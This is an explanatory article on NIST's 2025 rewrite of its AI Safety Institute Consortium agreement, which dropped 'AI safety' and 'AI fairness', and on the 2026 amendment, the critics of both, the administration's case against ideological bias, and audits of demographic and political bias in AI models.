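# The 2025 NIST Directive to Drop "AI Safety" and "AI Fairness" from AI Safety Institute Agreements

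## The institute, the consortium and the contract its members sign

In March 2025 the magazine *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, had sent a rewritten research agreement to the members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it sought from members, and now asked for work on "reducing ideological bias".

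AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI fairness is work to find and reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. Responsible AI is a looser label for developing and using AI with attention to its effects on people. Ideological bias is the Trump administration's term for political slant in AI systems. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April the president's directive against such bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, and people were asking how Republican priorities might shape the study of powerful AI systems at NIST. How much a reworded contract can shape that research depends on what its signers have promised and what happens to one who refuses.

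### A standards body and its AI institute

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, took its present name in 1988 and is part of the Department of Commerce. *NIST*, a short profile by the engineers' association IEEE, explains that the agency does not regulate industries or make its standards mandatory. Its influence therefore depends on others choosing to use its methods. Its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of an AI system.

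The AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Two days later, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety, her department announced that NIST would set up an institute to lead the government's AI safety work, mainly by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly its first director (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

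The institute had no more regulatory power than its parent, and no law authorized it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of the institute, blocked a bipartisan bill in 2024 that would have done so, and Axios (2025) reported that nobody had introduced a new one by late February 2025. Because one administration had created the institute without Congress, the next could rename, redirect or close it without Congress.

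### The consortium

The institute is a government office with federal staff. The consortium is a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that do joint research with the institute. NIST founded the consortium on November 2, 2023, the day after the Commerce announcement. In its call for members, NIST (2023) described the consortium as a core element of the new institute.

Any organization could apply by sending a letter of interest describing its expertise and planned contribution. NIST said in the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), that it would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It had received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium started work the next month with more than 200 members, by NIST's count,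 and the U.S. Department of Commerce put the number at about 280 around the first anniversary of Biden's order. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta all joined. Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not.

In the founding notice, NIST asked each member for technical expertise in "one or more" of 17 areas, including AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. Others were red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do), explainability, psychometrics, workforce skills and economic analysis. Members could also bring models, data, computing infrastructure or space for workshops. An organization with no interest in fairness could join by offering expertise in economic analysis, because members had no duty to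 work in every listed area.

NIST planned for the consortium's members to write mostly guidance. It wanted guidelines that industry standards could build on, benchmarks for capabilities that might cause harm, better methods of red teaming, places to test systems, tools for authenticating digital content, and research on how people make sense of AI in different settings. NIST wrote in the notice that the whole project was "in service of the priorities and taskings" of Biden's order, though it cited the Risk Management Framework as a second basis and three sets of statutory provisions as its legal authority. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the consortium lost much of its stated purpose but kept its legal authority.

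### What a member signs

NIST required members to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, the contract under which a non-federal body does joint research with a federal laboratory. The only exception was for organizations that the law bars from signing one, which NIST could admit under a separate agreement.

Applicants received the 2023 template. Under it, members pay $1,000 a year, get no money from NIST, and pay their own staff to do their share of the work. Appendix A contains the research plan, the skills NIST seeks from members, and the tasks of each working group. NIST's manager for the consortium may revise the working groups, which gives the agency some room to redirect the work without changing the rest of the contract. The term runs to January 2029, so NIST wrote the agreement under one president but it would cover nearly all of the next presidential term.

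Article 6.1 governs changes to the wording, and the procedure goes as follows:

1. NIST proposes an amendment, in identical words, to all the members that have signed the CRADA.
2. Every one of those members must accept it.
3. If a member does not sign in time, NIST may end the agreement with that member at once.

The third step prevents any member from using the second as a veto. Suppose that NIST sends an amendment to 280 members and two refuse to sign. NIST may end its agreements with those two, and the amendment then stands because all 278 remaining members have accepted it. A member also can't negotiate its own wording, because the text has to be the same for everyone. This procedure covers only members that signed the CRADA, not organizations on separate agreements. A member that would rather not wait for the deadline may leave with 30 days' notice.

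NIST formed the consortium to draw on outside expertise, so only a mass refusal by its members could make the agency hesitate. Without them, the consortium would be of little use to it.

A member that refuses to sign and leaves the consortium loses its seat in the working groups and the chance to help draft guidance that its competitors may follow. It loses no grant, since members receive none, and it saves $1,000 a year. The CRADA sets the terms of joint work with NIST and does not govern a member's other research. A university laboratory that studies unfair treatment in hiring software with its own money or another funder's can sign and continue its research, as can a company with a large safety team. A change in the research plan can affect the members' joint work with NIST and which organizations choose to take part, but it cannot by itself stop anyone from studying AI safety or AI fairness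 elsewhere.

### Testing of particular models

Article 4.6 of the 2023 template already excluded national-security testing of specific models from the consortium's work. This is sensible, because testing whether an unreleased model could help a novice build a weapon requires confidential access to the model, and that access would be hard to keep confidential among some 280 organizations, including the developer's competitors.

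The institute arranged this access by separate contracts. On August 29, 2024, it announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and another with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release and do joint research on evaluating their capabilities and risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the developers, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

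Both companies had also joined the consortium, so each had two contracts with the same agency: the consortium's CRADA and a separate agreement on testing frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) for dangerous abilities. The *Wired* report was about an amendment to the CRADA. That amendment left the testing agreements unchanged, so the report was not evidence that the government had stopped the tests.

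The testing agreements had their own weakness because they depended on good will. Axios reported on February 27, 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the institute was still doing national-security work on frontier models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. It also reported that the national security adviser had until March 6 to review the Biden administration's security memoranda. That review would include the directive that made the institute the government's "primary" contact with AI developers for voluntary testing.

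### The institute in early March 2025

By then the institute had been through a difficult six weeks. Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office, and on January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new policy for AI. The revocation did not abolish the institute, as Meyer noted, but it left the staff without the document that explained their purpose. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left at the start of the year to run a private standards organization. Kelly left the institute on February 5. In the post announcing her departure, which Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) quoted, she called the institute's future "bright" and its mission "vital".

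Two days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the White House had cancelled the institute's places at the AI Action Summit, the successor to the British meeting where Raimondo's department had announced the institute. The White House also cancelled trips for other officials from Commerce and Homeland Security. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two White House science and technology advisers.

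On February 11, Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). His four main points were that American AI should remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI "must remain free from ideological bias", and that it should create jobs for American workers. The phrase "ideological bias" appeared a month later in the consortium's agreement. Vance added that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

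Then, on February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people from its workforce of roughly 3,400, and described the institute as "gutted". The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported a similar number the same day, but warned that officials had not yet settled the final scope.

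The institute was vulnerable to layoffs because it was new. The administration was dismissing probationary employees, who are typically in their first year in a post and far easier to fire than other civil servants. Axios could not establish whether officials had singled out the institute for its subject or had picked the people who were easiest to fire.

Far fewer people lost their jobs than the February reports had suggested. On Monday, March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, 42 of them from the CHIPS offices. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) report the same figures, and Axios added that the 73 included no technical staff. Its sources had said a few days earlier that everyone at the institute had technical expertise. If both statements are right, none of the 73 worked at the institute. Dean Ball, a policy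 writer who wanted the government to keep the institute, wrote that week in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that virtually all its staff were on probation and that mass dismissal would have been an "existential threat" but "did not come to fruition".

Some doubt remains because the Axios reports rest on anonymous sources, who may not have meant the same thing by "technical" both times, and because neither outlet broke down by office the 31 people dismissed from outside the CHIPS program. The institute had lost its director and its place in Paris, but the safest reading is that it still employed most or all of the people who tested models.

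## How the agreement's wording changed in 2025 and 2026

NIST rewrote the consortium's CRADA twice after Trump returned to office. It published the original 2023 template, but no public copy of the March 2025 version has been found. Outsiders know that version from phrases Will Knight quoted in *Wired* that month. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reproduces almost all of his article. NIST sent the 2026 amendment directly to members, so its contents have to be pieced together from a Federal Register notice (NIST, 2026), NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, which quotes one clause, and NIST's page for new applicants.

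The middle column of the table below is the least reliable, because a phrase that Knight did not mention may still have been in the agreement.

| Part of the text | 2023 template and founding notice | March 2025 agreement, as quoted in *Wired* | 2026 amendment and the texts NIST published around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills sought from members | 17 areas, including AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness | Those three are gone; the rest of the list is unknown | 11 areas, with none of the three |
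| Synthetic content | "authenticating content and tracking its provenance"; "labeling synthetic content" | Both phrases are gone | "Authenticating Digital Content" is back as a focus area |
| Bias | AI fairness, as a skill | "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | A task group on "bias effects"; no mention of ideological bias in the public texts |
| American advantage | No such aim, by Knight's account | Testing tools "to expand America's global AI position" | Promoting the use of American AI |
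| Overall purpose | "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" | Unknown | "innovative and secure development and use of AI" |

### What NIST took out in 2025

A member needed only one of the listed skills, so people who worked in the three deleted areas could still qualify if they had another listed skill. A statistician who studied unequal error rates in face recognition, for example, could no longer join under AI fairness but could still join under test and evaluation methods or data documentation. NIST was editing its own document, and nothing that Knight quoted forbade members to use the deleted words, publish on those subjects or call their own work AI safety.

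The deletions about synthetic content (images, sound, video and text made by AI) probably mattered more, because they took tasks away from an existing group. In the 2023 template, NIST had asked a working group to help develop tools for tracing where content came from and for labeling content made by machines. Synthetic content was still one of the consortium's five areas of work in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

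Knight read this as "signaling less interest in tracking misinformation and deep fakes". That is plausible, given how hostile the new administration was to government work on misinformation, but it is not certain. Tools for tracing content have other uses, such as helping a bank decide whether the voice on the telephone belongs to its customer. The Biden order behind the original plan was also no longer in effect, which was a more routine reason to revise the tasks. The quoted phrases are not enough to determine which motive counted for more.

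Knight also wrote in *Wired* that the earlier agreement had encouraged work on identifying discriminatory behavior related to gender, race, age or wealth, but the 2023 template contains no such passage. NIST could revise the working groups on its own, so members may have been working from a later text by early 2025, and Knight may have compared the March 2025 agreement with that text. He may also have been summarizing some other paper that members had received. If there was a later text, NIST did not rewrite the 2023 template directly, and comparing the template with the March 2025 agreement could miss some deletions or date them wrongly. This doesn't affect the finding that the three skills were removed, since the template lists all of them and Knight reported all of them gone.

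### What NIST put in

The phrase "ideological bias" clearly comes from Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed about seven weeks before the *Wired* report. In it, he wrote that to maintain its leadership the United States must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a sentence that Knight quoted. Vance had repeated the first part of it in his Paris speech in February.

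The wording became milder between the order and the agreement. The order demands systems free of the bias, whereas the agreement asks members to prioritize "reducing" it. A laboratory can at least make a start on reducing bias by measuring a model's political slant before and after a change in its training, but nobody could certify that a system is free of bias without agreement on what a neutral answer to a political question looks like. The *Wired* headline, in which scientists "are told to remove" the bias "from powerful models", is closer to the order than to the agreement, which gives NIST no control over how OpenAI or Google trains its products.

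Knight's article gives no definition of ideological bias from the agreement, and researchers would need one. Without it, one member might count how often a chatbot refuses to write a speech for each party, while another might compare the chatbot's opinions with the average voter's. The same model could pass one test and fail the other, even though both members had done what NIST asked.

The new aim also differs from AI fairness. A hiring program that marks down women is unfair even if it never writes about politics. A chatbot that praises only one party's tax plan is politically biased, but it may treat all its users alike. The two aims overlap in some cases, such as when a model gives worse help to users who reveal their politics, but most work on one would not count as work on the other.

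In the second addition, NIST asked one working group, which Knight did not name, to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position". This goal makes sense for a standards agency, even though a good test gives the same result whoever benefits. Even if the tests are unbiased, American firms gain if foreign buyers trust American models because they have passed a respected test, or if other countries adopt American test methods. The danger would come from choosing or designing tests to favor American models. In the quoted words, NIST neither asks for this nor rules it out.

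It is unknown who wrote the new text. Knight could not establish whether David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, or anyone else there was involved. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit in the consortium, thought the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House. The shared vocabulary shows that the writers had the order in mind, but not whether the White House dictated the words or NIST's staff chose them in the hope of protecting the program. Either way, the agency was following its earlier practice, since the 2023 plan had also served a president's order.

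### The 2026 amendment

On May 29, 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and called it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. In the notice, NIST cited a 2020 law on AI research, Executive Order 14179, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as grounds for the change. It also revised the scope of the research and invited new members. Existing members did not have to reapply. NIST wrote in the notice that they "may be asked" to sign amendments, but in a press release the same day it wrote that they "must sign". By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member whose CRADA was still active.

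NIST's description of the consortium's purpose changed most clearly, from promoting the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" in 2023 to promoting "the development and use of AI" in 2026. The press release also listed "promoting the use of U.S.-developed AI technology and systems" among the group's aims, which continues the March 2025 language about America's position.

The list of skills is also shorter. The page for applicants asks for expertise in one or more of 11 areas, ten of which date from 2023. The new one is security vulnerabilities. Besides the three deletions that Knight reported, NIST has removed trustworthy AI, red teaming, human-AI teaming, and socio-technical methods, which study a system together with the people who use it. NIST may have cut these four in March 2025 without Knight mentioning it, or it may have done so later. The page is an imperfect guide to the amendment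 because NIST last edited it in October 2026 and had by then replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the list.

A subject can still be covered without its own heading. Much of red teaming, for example, would fit under security vulnerabilities. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) summarizes the notice and lists its focus areas, which include cybersecurity, privacy engineering, healthcare, agriculture, monitoring AI systems after release, and authenticating digital content, which NIST had apparently dropped in 2025. According to the same summary, NIST may also set up separate groups for research related to national security, choose their members at its sole discretion and impose extra security rules on them. The 2023 template had excluded national-security testing of specific models from the consortium.

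A focus area is only a subject that the consortium might take up. The work itself belongs to six task groups, which NIST described in the press release:

- One group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which NIST then passes to the private bodies that write the final standards.
- The evaluation methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
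- A third group prepares templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- The group on "Annotation for AI Risks & Validity" builds tools for NIST's ARIA program, which assesses the risks and effects of AI.
- The chemical and biological security group shares methods for measuring whether AI could contribute to such threats.
- The group on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", or BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

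NIST names four problems for BENGAL: misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning, and susceptibility to attack. Neither AI fairness nor ideological bias appears under "bias effects". The purpose is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models. NIST included misinformation even though *Wired* had reported 14 months earlier that the agency seemed to be losing interest in it.

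Two of the six groups work on risks that most people in the field would call AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the reorganization as part of a trend "away from safety". The vocabulary did move away from safety, but the subjects did so only partly, because the chemical and biological group deals with one of the dangers that safety researchers worry about most. Fairness is less represented, with no skill or task group of its own, although the ARIA group's interest in the "impacts" of AI might include some work on it.

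The phrase "reducing ideological bias", which made the March 2025 agreement famous, does not appear in the notice's summary, the press release, the FAQ or the applicants' page. The amendment may still contain it, and the notice cites the order the phrase came from. But as NIST describes them, none of the six groups has the task of measuring political slant.

### What members may say about the consortium

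NIST has publicly quoted only one clause of the amendment, on publicity. The clause provides a statement that members may use to say they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science "to promote innovative and secure development and use of AI". The corresponding 2023 wording had "trustworthy" and "responsible use". The statement adds that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product the members use.

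In the FAQ, posted on July 29, 2026, NIST told members that the amended CRADA limits what they can say publicly about the consortium to that text. It wrote that "any further public statements should not be made" and promised unspecified "appropriate action" against members that went beyond the wording. Members may share social media posts about the consortium only if NIST was the original source. A member that plans to publish "an external piece, such as an Op-Ed" should send the draft to NIST, whose staff will "review and clear the request" with the press office.

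A measurement agency has good reason to stop a company from hinting in its advertising that NIST has approved its chatbot, and a fixed statement with a disclaimer is a simple way to do that. The rule on op-eds is harder to justify this way, since an opinion article is seldom an advertisement. NIST also does not say which articles it means. The limit on statements "about the Consortium" suggests that the rule covers only articles about the consortium. If it covered all articles on AI, a university would have to send the agency every professor's column on the subject, and universities would be unlikely to agree to that knowingly. The FAQ gives no time limit for NIST's review and no grounds for refusal.

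Even on the narrow reading, the 2026 rules restrict what members may say, which the March 2025 deletions did not. Those deletions changed NIST's own vocabulary and left members free to use theirs. Under the 2026 rules, a member may still call its own research AI safety, but it needs clearance to tell a newspaper that the consortium has stopped working on fairness or that the consortium's work on biological risks is going well. The 2025 changes attracted far more attention, even though they limited members less.

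### Whether the research changed

When the *Wired* report appeared, Knight was unsure whether the new wording would much affect most researchers' work. The effect is not much clearer now, mainly because little is known about what the consortium did before or after the change. FedScoop noted in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

One partial exception is NIST's short account of the members' first in-person meeting, held at the University of Maryland in December 2024, before the rewrite. The consortium was then working on synthetic content, risk management for generative AI, evaluations, red teaming, and the safety and security of models. Members presented a voluntary template for organizations to report how they manage AI risks, work on how to judge whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment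 of the safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model they reach over the internet. None of the three presentations that NIST described was about AI fairness, so if deleting that term ended a fairness project, it was not one of those described.

There is little public record of the consortium's work after that meeting. NIST had expected to take applications from new members in 2025 but did not call for them until May 2026. It then spoke of "restarting" the chemical and biological group, so that group must have stopped at some point, and it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. This wording suggests that the consortium had been largely idle.

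A general loss of momentum explains the lull better than a purge of unwelcome topics does. The chemical and biological group also stopped, although its subject had nothing to do with fairness or misinformation and the administration never objected to it. The institute had lost its director and the order that gave it a purpose, and NIST spent part of the following year renaming and reorganizing. The March 2025 rewrite of the agreement may have added to the delay, if members hesitated over the new text or waited to see what NIST wanted, but no public record ties the start or the end of any project to that wording.

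Members do not seem to have left in large numbers. NIST counted more than 290 in December 2024, and its slides of March 27, 2026 again put the number under the consortium's CRADA at more than 290 (NIST, 2026). The list of members that NIST published under the new name includes Anthropic, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, and Black in AI, which supports Black researchers in the field. The mass refusal that might have made the agency hesitate therefore did not happen in 2025. The membership figures reflect how easy it was to stay more than what members believed, because a member with no active working group had little to object to.

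The 2026 amendment should be easier to test, since NIST has now named six groups and said roughly what each is supposed to produce. By early December there was no obvious public sign of a zero draft, a documentation template or a report from any of them, but four months is a short time for a standards project. Because of the publicity clause, outsiders will also mostly have to wait for NIST to announce any progress.

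## The objections and the case for the change

The argument over the March 2025 agreement began before anyone could know its effects. Knight quoted three researchers, and EMEA Tribune reproduces their remarks.

One researcher, who worked at an organization that was then a partner of the institute, asked Knight for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The researcher thought the administration no longer valued safety, fairness or responsibility in AI, and that algorithms might now discriminate by income or other demographic traits without anyone checking. The researcher said everyone except tech billionaires should expect AI to be "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly". Another, who had worked with the institute, was baffled by the new aim of human flourishing and asked, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?" Stella Biderman, the only one who gave her name, explained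 the change more than she criticized it. She was not surprised "that rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist".

The first researcher's prediction goes well beyond what the agreement could do. NIST never regulated algorithms, and a lender that discriminates by race breaks the law whatever the consortium's research plan contains. At most, the rewrite could deprive companies and regulators of better methods for detecting discrimination. That would be a real loss, but a slower one. The question about flourishing is a good one because a standards agency has to turn its aims into something it can measure, and nothing Knight quoted explains how to measure flourishing.

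Biderman's explanation fits the institute's weak position at the time. If she was right, the best argument for the rewrite is that NIST gave up some words to save the program, though nobody in the administration made that argument.

Three people can't speak for a consortium of more than 290 members, especially when one of the three had already stopped working with the institute. Other members may have kept quiet because they were afraid or didn't much care.

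### Critics outside the consortium

Genevieve Smith, who runs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the fullest direct reply. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) argued that AI systems work worse for some groups than for others, so a government that wants people to flourish has to study the problem. She added that calling fairness research "ideological" is itself a political stance. NIST did not call fairness research ideological in the passages Knight quoted, but Trump came close to doing so four months later.

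More than 200 researchers signed an open letter in March, *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. The letter did not mention the agreement, but it pointed out that in 2020 Trump's first administration made fairness and non-discrimination a principle for regulating AI, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as a Democratic invention. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who is better known for his warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

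Other critics mainly objected to other actions by the administration. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia". It also quotes Jason Corso of the University of Michigan, who was worried about cuts to federal funding and responsibility. In Congress, 22 House Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on April 2 to protest the firings at NIST. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney's *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues* (2025) reprints in full, includes questions about AI standards but nothing about the agreement.

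Some of the criticism also rested on a misreading. NIST had cut the three terms only from its own text, and Knight had written that its new instructions "eliminate mention" of them. But in the podcast *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, Hendrix (2025) told listeners that NIST had instructed scientists to eliminate the terms, and Biometric Update reported that scientists had to remove them from their own objectives.

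### The administration's case

The White House did not respond to Knight before he published, so its reasons have to come from later statements about related measures. The most detailed is Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it, he wrote that building "ideological biases or social agendas" into AI models can distort their output, and he called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies. His definition of DEI in AI covers the distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of racial or sexual representation, concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discrimination by race or sex.

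Trump gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The pictures of popes were inaccurate, the answer about the apocalypse was a bizarre moral judgment, and the refusal was clearly unfair, because the model gave a different result when only the race in the request changed. Specialists in AI fairness look for such cases, and NIST had just stopped asking for that expertise.

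The administration also argued that officials had used worthy-sounding causes as a cover for censorship. When Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to CIO Dive. House Republicans had made a similar charge about fairness. MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) reported that Representative Jim Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies on March 13 to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor speech. He wanted their communications with officials about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*.

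The complaint about slanted models is the stronger of the two because it cites things that models did. The complaint about censorship is hard to reconcile with the institute's lack of regulatory power. Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards," but the standards did not legally limit them. Officials can still pressure companies informally, and Jordan requested documents to look for proof of that, but the request itself does not show that it happened.

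### The order's critics and the guidance that followed

In the July order, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. At the signing, he promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025).

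Brookings, a Washington think tank, thought this campaign against top-down bias sounded like top-down censorship. It noted that the White House, in the AI Action Plan released with the order, also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accused the administration of trying to "strong-arm" companies into building its own ideology into their models.

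Trump partly answered this in the order, writing that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but has a duty as a buyer not to purchase slanted ones. He also let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model. But developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a large customer's preferences can affect what other people get. Trump also cited only the other side's ideology as an example of bias, which makes the critics' suspicion reasonable.

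The guidance that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued in December 2025 was milder than the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, materials for users and a way to report biased answers. Large developers usually have most of these already. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, but do not have to.

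Vought's memo also exempted agencies' work on general methods for testing AI, so it neither stopped NIST or the consortium from developing tests for fairness nor required them to develop tests for political slant.

By March 2026 Hickok (2026) was arguing, in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, that the rules were too weak because vendors could evaluate themselves and agencies had to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Her main example was Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. Her organization and others had warned the budget office that Grok had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet agencies kept using Grok,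 including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but if her account is right, the greater danger is that the government will enforce neutrality only against companies it dislikes, rather than that it will force every model to agree with it.

### Two audits with the same design

A hypothetical example suggests that demographic bias and political bias are the same kind of thing, although much of the dispute assumes that the first is a matter of science and the second a matter of opinion.

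Suppose an auditor sends a hiring program pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name, which is typically white on one and typically Black on the other. The program selects 60% of the first set and 42% of the second. The second rate is 70% of the first, below the four-fifths (80%) that US employment law uses as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. Another auditor sends a chatbot requests for campaign material that differ only in the party named. The chatbot refuses 5% of the requests for one party and 15% for the other.

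Both auditors changed one detail, held everything else fixed and counted the results. Both audits also need enough pairs, because with only 20 requests per party, the chatbot's figures would mean one refusal against three, which could easily be chance.

Tests for political bias can't support the same conclusions as tests for employment discrimination, because employment law has a convention about which rate to compare and politics doesn't. A chatbot that fulfills 95% of one party's requests and 85% of the other's refuses the second party three times as often, which sounds terrible. But the ratio of its fulfillment rates is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths test used in employment law.

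The law also requires that an applicant's race make no difference, so the hiring gap is a fault. But swapping the party in a request can change the facts. A speech praising a party for passing a certain law may be accurate for one party and false for the other. A chatbot that refuses only the false version is truthful but fails a test that requires equal refusals for both parties. In the July order, Trump asked for both truth and neutrality without ranking them.

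So the two kinds of bias call for much the same skills, and the dispute is over which differences count as faults and who decides. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy under Biden, told Hendrix that detecting a model's political slant was a fascinating research problem, but that scientists could not study it if they were "not allowed to talk about bias". The agreement did not ban such talk, but his point is still a reason to object to the rewrite, because NIST asked for less ideological bias while dropping the specialty whose researchers have the most practice at measuring bias.

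### What researchers have measured

Smith described two studies of demographic bias that she had worked on. In one, she and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American and British English, its responses were 9% worse on comprehension, 15% worse on condescension and 25% worse on demeaning content. Someone who writes in African American English could therefore get poorer help from a chatbot that handles public benefits, even if nobody intended it.

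The other study examined models that generate images from text. When the researchers asked for financial analysts, only 16% of the images included women, although women make up 43.9% of the profession in the United States. This is inaccurate, so it should count as a fault under the truth-seeking principle. But a developer who trained the model to show more women might be doing what Trump called the manipulation of "sexual representation". Bad adjustments of this sort are also a plausible source of the female popes. A standard for telling good corrections from bad ones would help, and work on AI fairness is a natural place to look for it.

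The evidence on political slant is more mixed than the administration's examples. Knight cited a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning perspectives. That algorithm ranked posts rather than writing them, so the finding is weak evidence about chatbots. *Do language models favor their home countries?* covers favoritism toward world leaders in four leading language models. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, favored China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

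The government tried to measure political slant itself in September 2025, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. The test consisted of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so any slant it found came from the models themselves, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

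The detailed rates are less dramatic than the headline. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated misleading party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference in English is only four to six answers out of 190. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported a similar gap between languages for a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's because CAISI had enlarged the set of questions by then.

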